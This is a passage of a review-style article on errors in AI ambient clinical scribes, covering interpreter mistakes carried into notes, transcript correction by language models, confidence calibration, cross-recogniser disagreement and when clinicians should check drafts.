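A parent said in Spanish that a child coughed at night and wheezed, but the interpreter left out the wheezing. Vendor B's note mentioned only the cough, while Vendor A's also included the wheezing, so Vendor A's scribe must have used the Spanish.

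The low numbers for the clinician's speech leave out interpreting errors that reached the patient but not the note. In one visit the clinician advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. The interpreter's version adds up to 6 grams of paracetamol a day, above the usual limit of 4 grams. Both notes correctly recorded six hours, so the researchers counted no carried-over error. Anyone reading the note later would think the patient had received the right advice.

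Some of the coding is open to dispute. In another visit, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient answered no, and both notes recorded that the patient denied black stools, although nobody had asked about them in Spanish. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as a carried-over error because the interpreter's omission led to a false statement in the note. One could also call it a scribe error, since the software attached the patient's "no" to a question the patient never heard.

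A second disputed case involved only vendor A. The patient said in Spanish that they didn't hear well, the interpreter left this out, and the note recorded "no other hearing problems". Nobody had said that in either language, so it is closer to invented text than to a carried-over error. If neither kind of unsupported denial counts as carried over, vendor A's total falls from 11 to 9 and vendor B's from 12 to 11. Errors in interpreting the patient still carry over more often (7 of 10 for vendor A and 10 of 10 for vendor B) than errors in interpreting the clinician (2 for vendor A and 1 for vendor B).

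With only ten errors in each direction, one case changes a rate by ten percentage points. The researchers chose the errors, so the totals don't estimate how often mistakes reach notes in real care. It's also unclear how many of the missing details the scribes would have left out anyway, because the study didn't include correctly interpreted versions of the same visits.

The study can't show where in the software a detail was lost, because the researchers had only the finished notes. Vendor B might have failed to recognise the Spanish word for wheezing, or it might have transcribed the word correctly and its note-writing model then followed the interpreter's English. The intermediate transcripts would show which happened. Because every patient spoke Spanish and every clinician spoke English, the study also can't show whether a scribe favours English or favours clinicians. Testing that would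 require visits in which the clinician speaks Spanish and the patient speaks English.

*Beyond Time Saved* examined six published evaluations of ambient scribes in routine care and found that none analysed results by patients' language.

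## How transcription errors reach the clinical note

An ambient scribe can copy a mistake by an interpreter or by its own speech recogniser into the note. A transcription error may become a firm statement in the patient's record, but it may also disappear, because most of the words in a transcript never reach the note and the language model that writes the note can sometimes work out what a garbled word should have been.

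### Four ways a misheard word can end up

The table shows how a patient's words can reach the note with a drug name misheard or a "not" missing. Fexofenadine treats hay fever, metformin treats diabetes and warfarin prevents blood clots. The conversations are invented, but *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) reports the misspelling in the first row and the confusion between metformin and warfarin in the last.

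| Outcome | Patient says | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | I take fexofenadine for hay fever | I take fexifenadine for hay fever | Takes fexofenadine for hay fever |
| Omission | I take fexofenadine for hay fever | I take fix of any dean for hay fever | Has hay fever |
| Copying | I'm not taking warfarin | I'm taking warfarin | Takes warfarin |
| Confident false statement | I take metformin | I take warfarin | On long-term warfarin to prevent clots |

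In the last row, nobody mentioned a reason or a duration. The note-writing model added them because they usually go with warfarin, and the extra detail makes the error look more credible. Omissions are also hard to spot because, as Kuhn points out, a draft that leaves out a symptom or a qualifying detail may show no sign of the gap.

### Why some words are easier to repair

The note-writing model has no audio, so it can only weigh what the transcript contains against what would make sense in the conversation:

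$$P(\text{said} \mid \text{written}, \text{context}) \propto P(\text{written} \mid \text{said}) \times P(\text{said} \mid \text{context})$$

This is Bayes's rule again, with the transcript in place of the sound. The first factor on the right is now the chance that the recogniser would produce this transcript if the patient had said a particular word. "Fexifenadine" is easy to correct because it isn't a word, and only one hay fever drug has a name so close to it.

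Dose errors are harder to detect. If the recogniser writes "50 mg" for "15 mg", the result is still an ordinary dose, so nothing suggests an error. The model that writes the note can also change a dose that the recogniser got right. Suppose the transcript correctly lists a patient's dose as 15 mg, and the recogniser confuses 15 and 50 one time in twenty. From the transcript alone, the odds are 19 to 1 that the dose is 15 mg. But if patients are 40 times as likely to take 50 mg as 15 mg, the combined odds are about two to one in favour of 50 mg. Changing the dose to 50 mg would be right for most patients with that transcript, but it would put the wrong dose in this patient's note.

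An unexpected symptom can look like a recognition error. People's names are difficult because the rest of the conversation rarely reveals them, and a new drug may be missing from the model's training data.

### What correction does to a transcript

Some systems have a language model correct the transcript before another step turns it into a note. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, Fatapour and colleagues tested Whisper and WhisperX, which is built on Whisper, on clinical texts spoken by native and non-native English speakers. Both made significantly more errors for the non-native speakers. Correcting the transcripts with GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy.

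That result is for overall accuracy, which can rise even when the correction step adds errors, for example if it repairs fifty words and replaces five correct ones with plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o may therefore still have added false content. The result also doesn't measure the accuracy of notes that a model would write from the corrected transcripts.

Adedeji and colleagues used 191 simulated consultations in English: 25 from Nigeria, 57 from the UK and 109 from the US. They gave the transcripts to language models from 2024, ten lines at a time, with instructions to fix errors while considering accents and medical context. The table shows the word error rate (WER) before and after correction by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

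| Recogniser | Nigeria | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.2% → 8.5% |
| NVIDIA Canary | 24.2% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.1% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 14.2% → 18.2% | 10.0% → 12.1% | 6.3% → 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

Correction improved every result for the two weakest recognisers and worsened every result for the two strongest. Adedeji and colleagues suggest that correction works better when the recogniser and the correcting model have different strengths, since Gemini made its own transcripts worse but improved two of Soniox's three results. However, Gemini also made Amazon's transcripts worse, so self-correction can't be the only cause.

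Simple arithmetic explains much of the pattern. Let $e$ be the share of words that are wrong, $r$ the share of those that correction repairs, and $d$ the share of correct words that it spoils. Leaving added words aside, the new error rate is

$$e_{\text{new}} = e(1 - r) + (1 - e)d$$

If correction repairs 20% of the wrong words and spoils 2% of the right ones, an error rate of 25% falls to 21.5%, but one of 5% rises to 5.9%. A good recogniser leaves few errors to repair and many correct words to spoil. (Some of the increase may also be harmless, because WER counts it as an error when a model tidies up somebody's grammar.)

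The repairs were mostly small. When Canary replaced one medical term with another, 68% to 79% of the wrong terms differed from the right ones by fewer than five characters, and correction fixed about two-thirds of these. Correction worked less well when the wrong word was plausible or when a drug name in the transcript was very different from the right one.

The study also provides some evidence that correction adds false content. After correction, Canary's transcripts of the Nigerian consultations had 44 fewer wrongly substituted medication names, but 12 more medication names with no counterpart in the correct transcript. They also had 10 more such terms for substance use and 6 more for measurement results. These are net changes, so correction could have introduced more false terms than the figures show. The paper doesn't list the added drugs or assess how much harm they could do. Its medical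 error rate gives every wrong term equal weight, including "ampicillin" in place of "amoxicillin", a different antibiotic.

*Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports more reassuring results. Correction slightly raised GPT-4o Transcribe's median score for word overlap with the correct text, from 0.947 to 0.960 out of 1, and the researchers counted no hallucinations before or after. Whisper large-v2 had hallucinations in 28.5% of its transcripts. But a count of hallucinations can miss a wrong word that replaces a right one. In the single-speaker test by O'Kane and colleagues, GPT-5's corrections introduced four new clinically significant errors while removing 51.

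That test also suggests correction may matter more for longer recordings. Each additional 100 words multiplied the odds of a clinically significant error in GPT-4o Transcribe's output by 2.65. After GPT-5 corrected the transcripts, there was no significant link between length and these errors.

Language models can also try to repair speaker labels by inferring the likely speaker from the words. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled Gemini's transcripts of the Nigerian consultations, the speaker-attributed error rate for patients was 20.8%, compared with 24.7% for Soniox's own labels and transcripts. But Gemini's transcripts had far fewer wrong words, so Claude's labels may have been no better than Soniox's.

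### A count of errors in commercial scribes' notes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined finished notes. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, and collected 565 notes in June and August 2026. Fifty-seven of the consultations were UK recordings that Adedeji and colleagues had also used, in which actors played the patients and the clinicians were real. Another 45 were simulated US visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves.

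AI models also did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 searched every note for possible errors and kept 5,898 that it rated important enough. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each one with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so, for example because the note paraphrased the transcript, the clinical inference was reasonable or the error was clinically unimportant. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which covered roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches could find the same one.

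| Scribe | Input | Notes | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text transcript | 282 | 21.3% |
| B | Audio | 141 | 40.4% |
| C | Audio | 142 | 42.3% |
| All | | 565 | 31.3% |

The 31.3% rate depends heavily on the strict definition of an error. For a sample of 115 notes, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review the same candidate errors and keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. This raised the share of notes with an error from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the paper, upheld 32 of 33 verified findings. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, so an ordinary clinical standard would probably give a rate well above 31.3%.

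The test conditions could also have raised the rate. The scribes had no patient records, and some of the errors were invented names, sexes or dates. Excluding those errors, 24.8% of notes still had at least one. The researchers' company, Composo, builds evaluation tools, though the test used none of its commercial products.

A note can be wrong even when the words in it were spoken. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then withdrew the proposal, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note read "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B's note had the same error. All eleven findings of this kind came from that consultation, so they can't be used to estimate how often scribes record a withdrawn decision.

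### Recognition errors and summarising errors

Fox and colleagues did not record where in the software each error began, but scribe A received the transcript as text, so none of its 128 findings can be a recognition error. The transcript contained the clinician's change of mind about the splint, but scribe A still got the treatment wrong. It also left out diagnoses that the clinician had stated, which accounted for 53 findings. In one consultation, the clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the advice without the diagnosis.

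Scribes B and C worked from audio, so their errors could have begun at either stage. Both described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations in which no examination took place. A misheard word or two can't easily explain these descriptions. All three scribes recorded planned tests as done, and scribe A's examples confirm that this can happen without a recognition error.

Other mistakes look more like transcription errors. Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an allergy tablet. In another note it replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for period pain, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. It also turned a temperature of 37°C into 13.7°C. The wrong words sound somewhat like the right ones, but without the scribe's own transcript we can't be sure that transcription caused the mistakes.

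Inaudible speech can also lead to a false statement in the note. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording didn't capture the patient's answer to a question about allergies, and scribe B's note listed an aspirin allergy. A clinician who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

The difference between scribe A's error rate and the others' does not isolate the effect of speech recognition, because the products use different software to write notes and scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation. A fair comparison would give the same note-writing model two transcripts of the same visit. Jiang and colleagues did this with their acted consultations, passing clean and noisy versions through the same recogniser and the same language model, with fixed instructions. When noise led the recogniser to invent text, the structured note included symptoms or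 drugs that nobody had mentioned, which could make a patient seem more urgently ill.

Omissions are harder to trace, because a detail can disappear at either stage and leave nothing behind. Their reported share of errors also varies between studies. They made up 23.1% of the findings by Fox and colleagues, but 54% to 86% of the errors in the earlier audits that the paper reviews. The AI reviewers in the Fox study accepted only 6.1% of the possible omissions, compared with 24.6% of the possible fabrications. They also treated a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading. The share of notes with an omission differs less between studies. It was 15.4% in the Fox study and 18% in one earlier trial, where physicians reported on their own notes.

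The note-writing model alone can change what gets left out. In an example from *ASCRIBE* (2026), which tests models on Thai consultations, three versions of a note kept eight, seven and six of the same eleven facts. All three included the patient's dizziness, nausea and headache, but they differed on details such as how long the patient had worked with chemicals that day.

### When WER predicts the quality of the note

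*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) is partly right to argue that "transcript quality effectively determines note quality", because the note-writing model works mainly from the transcript and can only guess at facts missing from it. But an accurate transcript doesn't guarantee an accurate note. Scribe A never had to recognise speech and still made errors in about a fifth of its notes.

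Many wrong words also do little damage, because people repeat important things. If the recogniser garbles each mention of a fact with probability $p$, and the speakers mention it $k$ times, the chance that it garbles every mention is

$$P(\text{every mention garbled}) = p^k$$

With $p$ at 20%, a headache mentioned five times has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being missing from the transcript, while a dose mentioned once has a 1 in 5 chance. The formula assumes the errors are independent, which is often false. A recogniser may get a drug's name wrong every time if the name is missing from its vocabulary or if it can't handle the speaker's pronunciation.

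Repetition helps explain why notes can seem much better than the transcripts behind them. In the summarising test by Sanni and colleagues, using automatic transcripts instead of human ones typically lowered the AI judge's scores by only two to five points, and BERTScores did not differ significantly. The AI judge's scores closely followed those of human experts (correlation 0.82), so the drop was probably real but too small for BERTScore to detect. Draper and colleagues also found that accent had no significant effect on the number of errors in a scribe's notes.

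*Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* reports a similar result from a telephone survey outside clinical care. WER was 9.6% for non-native English speakers and 6.4% for native speakers, yet GPT-4o extracted the non-native speakers' answers slightly more accurately. Two participants had high WERs, but GPT-4o's accuracy was high for one and lower for the other. GPT-4o did worst on household income, which is hard to infer from the rest of the conversation.

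WER is most informative when the differences are large and the rest of the system stays the same. If background voices more than triple a recogniser's WER, as they did in Jiang's test, or if the software leaves out most of an interview, repetition and context can't recover all the missing facts. WER also matters more when the note-writing model is weak. In Sanni's test, automatic transcripts reduced the smaller Llama model's performance more than GPT-4o's.

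A difference of a few percentage points in word error rate (WER) is a weak guide to which of two products will produce the better note. The Nigerian consultations averaged 1,437 words, so one percentage point of WER is about 14 words. Whether the errors include a dose or a "not" matters more than whether there are 14 more of them. A better score for one component doesn't always improve the final output either. In DASHA, improving only the diarizer made the list of conditions worse.

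Ellis and colleagues tried to replace word error rate (WER) with a measure of clinical effect. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct and faulty versions of what a patient had said and had it rate how much the error would change a clinician's understanding. Gemini matched the rating two clinicians had agreed on in 90% of 50 test cases, while the clinicians' own first ratings matched the agreed rating in 94% and 80%. The method could help a hospital compare recognisers before buying one, but it needs a correct transcript, which nobody has during a routine visit. It also rates only the transcript, so a tester would still have to compare the finished note with the recording to learn whether an error had reached the patient's record.

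## Can the system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

In routine care, nobody has a correct transcript to compare with the software's, so any warning has to come from the recogniser's own calculations, a second recogniser, the recording or the finished note. Most tests of these signals used general speech, and none of the tests below measured a recogniser's confidence scores in real consultations.

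### How a recogniser scores its own words

A confidence score is the system's own estimate that a word or passage is right. Recognisers write words in pieces. At each step the model gives every piece in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$c(y_t) = \frac{e^{s_t[y_t]}}{\sum_{v} e^{s_t[v]}}$$

Here $s_t[v]$ is the raw score of piece $v$ at step $t$, and $y_t$ is the piece the recogniser wrote. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) averages the pieces' probabilities to get a confidence score for the whole word. For example, a recogniser might write "metformin" as "met", "form" and "in", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.97. The word's confidence score is then 0.84, which partly hides the low probability of the first piece.

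A low score can reveal a garbled drug name or a word partly covered by noise. An error that sounds like the right word and fits the sentence is much less likely to get a low score, because both the audio and the learned word patterns support it. Harrington and colleagues found many such substitutions in their transcripts and doubt that human checkers would notice them. A high score also doesn't show that the word was audible. In the silencing experiment by Sailor and colleagues, many words stayed probable after their sound was removed.

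### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence scores and how often the output is in fact right. If a recogniser is well calibrated, about 80% of the words it scores at 0.8 are correct. To measure this, researchers sort words into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest one:

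$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\right| \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_k \left|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\right|$$

where $n_k$ is the number of words in group $k$ and $N$ is the total.

Jia and Van hamme measured both on non-medical English. They compared raw softmax scores with a small added model that estimates confidence from the scores and ranks of the pieces the recogniser considered. The figures are for whole words, in percentage points.

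| Test speech | Raw scores: ECE / MCE | Added model: ECE / MCE |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, like the training data | 1.7 / 17.9 | 0.4 / 8.2 |
| American volunteers reading sentences | 23.8 / 47.2 | 18.6 / 32.8 |
| The same, after training the added model on such recordings | 23.8 / 47.2 | 2.3 / 12.2 |
| Dinner-party conversation, after adapting both models to it | 10.8 / 23.6 | 3.4 / 7.5 |

The recogniser got 4.6% of words wrong on the audiobooks and 45.8% on the volunteers' sentences, so the scores were less reliable on the recordings with more errors. Using recordings from the target setting recovered most of the lost reliability. A clinic would need its own audio, with correct transcripts, to do the same, and Jia and Van hamme say each new language requires retraining. Their recognisers were small research models, so a commercial system's figures could differ considerably.

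In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper to score a finished transcript against its audio. Even the smallest version outperformed a strong add-on confidence model on eight datasets unlike its training data.

To help find errors, confidence scores must rank wrong words below right ones, which good calibration alone doesn't ensure. If 90% of words are right and the software gives every word a score of 0.90, the scores are perfectly calibrated but can't show which words to check. Calibration and ranking can even conflict. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), calibrating one recogniser reduced its overconfidence but narrowed the gap between the scores of right and wrong words.

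### Using confidence to find wrong words

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on 90 three-minute recordings of general English speech. They flagged every word whose confidence score fell below a threshold, then measured the share of flagged words that were wrong (precision) and the share of wrong words that they had flagged (recall). The table shows five of the nine recognisers.

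| Recogniser | Average best threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 0.87 | 49% | 64% |
| Amazon | 0.92 | 52% | 56% |
| Whisper | 0.70 | 48% | 54% |
| Google | 0.94 | 41% | 50% |
| AssemblyAI | 0.55 | 46% | 36% |

About half the flags were false alarms, and about half the wrong words had no flag. The best threshold differed widely between products, so a clinic can't reuse one product's setting on another. These results make the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after seeing the right answers. The results also exclude 7,489 words that the systems omitted, which have no score. Judging by the reported word error rates, those were between a sixth and a fifth of all errors.

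In the same study, 36 people corrected German transcripts from Whisper while listening to the audio once. They cut the WER by 47% with no highlighting, by 48% when the editing software underlined low-confidence words, and by 45% when it underlined more of them. The differences were not significant. A clinician reviewing a note has more time but usually isn't listening to the audio.

### Disagreement and selective review

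A second recogniser provides a check that doesn't depend on the first one's confidence scores. Software lines up the two transcripts and marks the words that differ. The marks can reveal substituted words, as well as missing or invented words, where one transcript has a word and the other has a gap. The comparison can't reveal places where both recognisers make the same error, and with only two recognisers it doesn't show which one is wrong.

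*Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* (Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) tested the idea with eight recognisers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Speechmatics and two versions of Whisper. The audio was about eight hours of English medical lectures from YouTube, each with one speaker. These lectures are closer to clinical speech than the audio in the other tests, but they contain no patients or conversation. The researchers took the majority's choice at each word position, counted how many systems agreed with it, and compared the result with a transcript that a biomedical engineer had corrected.

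| Systems that agreed | Share of positions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 71.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 to 6 | 25.8% | 17.2% |
| 3 or fewer | 2.8% | 56.3% |

Such a signal makes selective review possible: the software accepts the passages it is most certain about, and the least certain ones go to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of output that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate within that share:

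$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{all}} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{\text{accepted}}$$

A stricter threshold lowers both. The lecture data show how much one falls relative to the other. The error rates in the last column are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Positions sent to a person | Coverage | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted words |
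|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 6.4% |
| 3 or fewer systems agree | 97.2% | about 25% | about 5.0% |
| 5 or fewer agree | 81.9% | 81.9% | 1.4% |
| 6 or fewer agree | 71.4% | 93.7% | 0.6% |

At the strictest setting, about four in five of the flagged words had been transcribed correctly. Some of those false alarms were avoidable, because the alignment treated "pain" and "pain," as different words. No setting would have caught the 78 errors (1.6% of the total) on which all eight systems agreed.

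The trade-off would probably be worse in a clinic. Noise, interruptions and unfinished sentences would cause more disagreements, and a hospital is more likely to run two recognisers than eight. The choice of the second recogniser also matters, because two systems that struggle with the same speech add little to each other, as with the two oldest systems in the test, which did well and badly on the same lectures. The engineer could also consult the majority transcript, which may have hidden some errors the systems shared.

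### One threshold, unequal protection

This example uses invented numbers. A clinic accepts every passage that its AI scribe scores at 0.90 or above and has a person check the rest. The patients fall into two accent groups, and the recogniser's confidence scores are too high for one of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted at 0.90 | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong among the accepted | 40 (5%) | 90 (15%) |

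The clinic already checks twice as many passages for group B as for group A, yet group B's accepted passages are three times as likely to be wrong. If group A supplied 90% of the accepted passages, the overall error rate would be 6%, and a clinic that watched only that figure would miss the problem.

A higher threshold for group B might lower its error rate to 5%, provided the scores rank its passages well, but it would send even more passages to a person. Choosing that threshold requires test recordings from the group. If 10 of 200 accepted passages are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. Small groups are therefore the hardest to protect. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), which covers machine learning in general, notes that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups and can miss gaps within them.

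None of the studies here measured error rates at a fixed confidence threshold for different accents, in clinical or general speech. The nearest evidence is from the medical lectures, where requiring at least seven systems to agree would have sent 30.8% of word positions to a person for Singaporean speakers and 23.4% for Americans. With ten Singaporean and eight American speakers, the difference could come from individual voices or topics, and Karbalaie and colleagues call it exploratory. They don't report whether the accepted words were equally accurate for both groups.

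Confidence scores tend to fall for speech that recognisers handle badly. In *Beyond WER: Probing Whisper's Sub-token Decoder Across Diverse Language Resource Levels* (2025), Liang, Ballier and colleagues ran Whisper large-v2 on about ten minutes of non-medical read speech in each of 20 languages. Average confidence was lower in languages with less training data, which ranged from 13,344 hours for German to 21 for Basque. An older clinical study, *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data* (2022), found lower confidence and more errors for people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment than for healthy people. But a lower score protects patients only if it falls far enough. Neither study shows that it does, because a group's confidence could drop by five points while its accuracy drops by twenty.

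Ranking can also be weaker in some languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (November 2026) tested language models on written questions, not speech. The models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones much less well in African languages than in English. The scores did about as badly on the hardest English questions, so the gap may arise because the models found the questions harder in African languages. Whatever the cause, the scores would be less useful to a clinic for spotting errors in those languages.

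### Warnings from the recording

Software can estimate the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by measuring the sound's power while somebody talks and again during pauses:

$$\widehat{\text{SNR}} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{talk}} - P_{\text{pause}}}{P_{\text{pause}}}\right)$$

The subtraction removes the noise that continues under the speech. Other tools, such as DNSMOS and NISQA, predict how listeners would rate the sound, though *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) warns that they may be biased by their training recordings.

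A low SNR estimate can reveal a distant microphone or a loud fan early enough for someone to fix it. It won't reveal an unfamiliar accent, a rare drug name or an alarm that covers a single spoken dose, and the formula counts a television's voice as speech. Across the 50 medical lectures, estimated SNR was almost unrelated to how much the recognisers disagreed, but the recordings were fairly clean, so noise had little chance to affect the results.

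Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested whether confidence falls as it should when noise rises, in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*. They added artificial noise that had the rhythm of speech to 400 non-medical sentences, at 29 noise levels, and transcribed them with an English version of Whisper. WER rose quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but calibration held until the SNR was between −5 and −10 dB. Below −5 dB, where the noise has more than three times the power of the speech, 11.1% of the word pieces were wrong but had a confidence score of at least 0.7.

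Adjusting the confidence scores for the signal-to-noise ratio reduced the expected calibration error only from 8.6 to 8.2 points. Adjusting only the pieces that a trained classifier flagged as overconfident reduced it to 3.6. The researchers had first removed transcripts with obvious invented text, so these figures understate the problem in heavy noise.

Overlap warnings come from diarization. Many diarizers estimate, for each fraction of a second, the probability of silence, of each person speaking alone and of two people speaking together. The software can flag stretches where overlap is most probable, because an answer there may be missing or under the wrong name. Word confidence doesn't cover speaker labels, which were often wrong for short replies in the home visits that Zolnoori and colleagues studied.

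*On the calibration of powerset speaker diarization models* (2024) found that diarizers, which label who is speaking when, were fairly well calibrated on recordings like their training data. On unfamiliar kinds of recording, they missed a lot of speech without any sign of uncertainty. A system may therefore miss a quiet "no" spoken during a clinician's question without flagging a possible error.

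Language identification works similarly. The recogniser gives each language a probability, and a near tie between, say, Spanish and English suggests a mixed passage or the wrong language setting. But one English drug name in a long Spanish sentence barely changes the probabilities, even though Okocha and Grant found that errors can cluster where speakers switch languages. *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models* (2026) looks for switches in shorter stretches of audio, though its purpose is to find training data. High confidence about the language also doesn't guarantee an accurate transcript, since a recogniser can identify Kannada correctly and still get most of the words wrong.

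### Why invented text and omissions escape

The probability of each piece of text depends on the pieces before it, so the later words in a stock phrase tend to get high probabilities. For example, if Whisper transcribed a silence as "Thank you for watching", the four words might have probabilities of 0.30, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95 (illustrative figures). Only the first word has a low probability, and the average is 0.78.

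*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect invented text in transcripts of company earnings calls. People had marked invented text in 858 of 3,611 transcripts by Whisper large-v3. The share is high because *HALAS* (2026), the source of the data, had picked the clips on which recognisers disagreed most. The table gives F1 scores for methods that need no correct transcript.

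| Signal | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whisper's own values: average probability, repetition and chance of no speech | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash reading the transcript | 32.8% |
| Features of the text, such as words crammed into too little time | 37.7% |
| Whisper's internal activity while writing | 62% to 66% |

Whisper's own values were no better at detecting invented passages than flagging every clip. Its internal activity was far more informative, but customers of a hosted service can't see it. All three kinds of detector tested missed the same 12% of invented passages, although two of them had the correct transcript. Nearly all of these passages were single short words such as "was", but an inserted "not" would be just as short and could reverse the meaning of a clinical record.

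A detector can also report too often that nobody spoke. *The Null Token Knows* (2026) strengthens a "no message" signal inside Whisper and tests the change in 15 languages. For large-v3, the share of non-speech clips that produced words fell from 81.8% to 8.3%, with little harm to the transcription of real speech. For the medium-sized model, it fell from 75.0% to 0.3%, but the model then typically returned nothing for 84% of clips with speech.

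A recogniser scores only the words it writes, so an omitted word has no confidence score. The remaining words may all have high confidence, so omitting a faint answer can even raise the transcript's average confidence. Detecting the omission requires returning to the audio. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a detector that examines the audio a recogniser passed over between two words and estimates how many words are missing there. It also scores the words the recogniser wrote.

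The October 2026 test used an NVIDIA recogniser on real meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The baseline is entropy, which measures how widely the recogniser spreads its probability over alternatives. Each figure is the share of errors found when 70% of the flags are correct, counting only errors that a close microphone would have avoided.

| Recordings | Entropy | New detector |
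|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | 4.0% | 32.5% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 meetings | 6.3% | 39.4% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 18.5% | 49.4% |
| DiPCo dinner parties | 11.0% | 10.0% |

Even the better detector missed at least half the errors at this setting. But it works during the conversation, so the software can ask the speaker to repeat what came between two words. In simulations with repeated speech, this cut WER by up to 24%. Interrupting a consultation has drawbacks that the test didn't measure, but a patient who is still in the room can supply the missing answer.

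### Comparing the note with the transcript

The last signal covers the note-writing step. Software splits the note into single claims, and a language model looks for support for each one in the transcript:

$$\text{support rate} = \frac{\text{claims that the transcript supports}}{\text{all claims in the note}}$$

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* used GPT-4o to score nursing notes in this way. It counted a note as containing invented content if any claim was unsupported or, under a looser rule, if fewer than 95% of claims were supported. The looser rule would pass a note with one unsupported claim in twenty, even if that claim concerned a drug allergy.

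The study checked notes against reference transcripts. In routine care, the software has only the recogniser's transcript. If a patient says "metformin" and the transcript has "warfarin", a note that reads "on long-term warfarin to prevent clots" would be flagged for the duration and the reason, which nobody mentioned, but not for the drug. The support rate also doesn't count anything the note leaves out. A second check could test whether each fact in the transcript appears in the note, but a good note omits most of what people say, so the checker would have to judge which omissions matter. Such judgements can change the result substantially, as they did when Fox and colleagues loosened their definition of an error.

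Vendors already use similar checks. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes the company's work on unsupported claims and an opportunity to reduce errors "to the point of near-elimination". According to HLTH's *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (2025), the company aims to remove such claims before clinicians receive the note. Yet in a case a clinician described to Guo and colleagues, Abridge recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. If somebody in the room had mentioned the transplant, a search for supporting words would have found them and could have missed the error.

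## Deciding when a person must check or take over

Automatic warnings miss omissions, wrong speaker labels and mistakes that sound right, so people still have to check what speech AI writes. Checking takes time, and some kinds of check can't reveal certain errors. A clinic has to decide which visits need which check, and when to stop using the software.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

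$$p \times d \times H > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the draft contains a consequential error, meaning one that could change the patient's care. $d$ is the chance that the check finds the error and somebody corrects it, $H$ is the harm the error would do, and $C$ is the effort the check takes. $H$ and $C$ need the same unit, and the two examples below use minutes of staff time. An $H$ of 200 therefore means that the clinic would spend up to 200 minutes to prevent one such error. All the numbers are invented.

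In a quiet routine visit, a patient with stable blood pressure sees a clinician who speaks the same language, and the treatment stays the same. Suppose $p$ is 2% and $H$ is 200 minutes. Reading the note takes one minute and catches half the errors, so it prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 minutes of harm, twice the time it takes. Replaying the ten-minute recording might then catch 60% of the errors that reading missed. But the chance that an error remains is already down to 1%, so replaying takes ten minutes and prevents only 0.01 × 0.6 × 200 = 1.2 minutes of harm.

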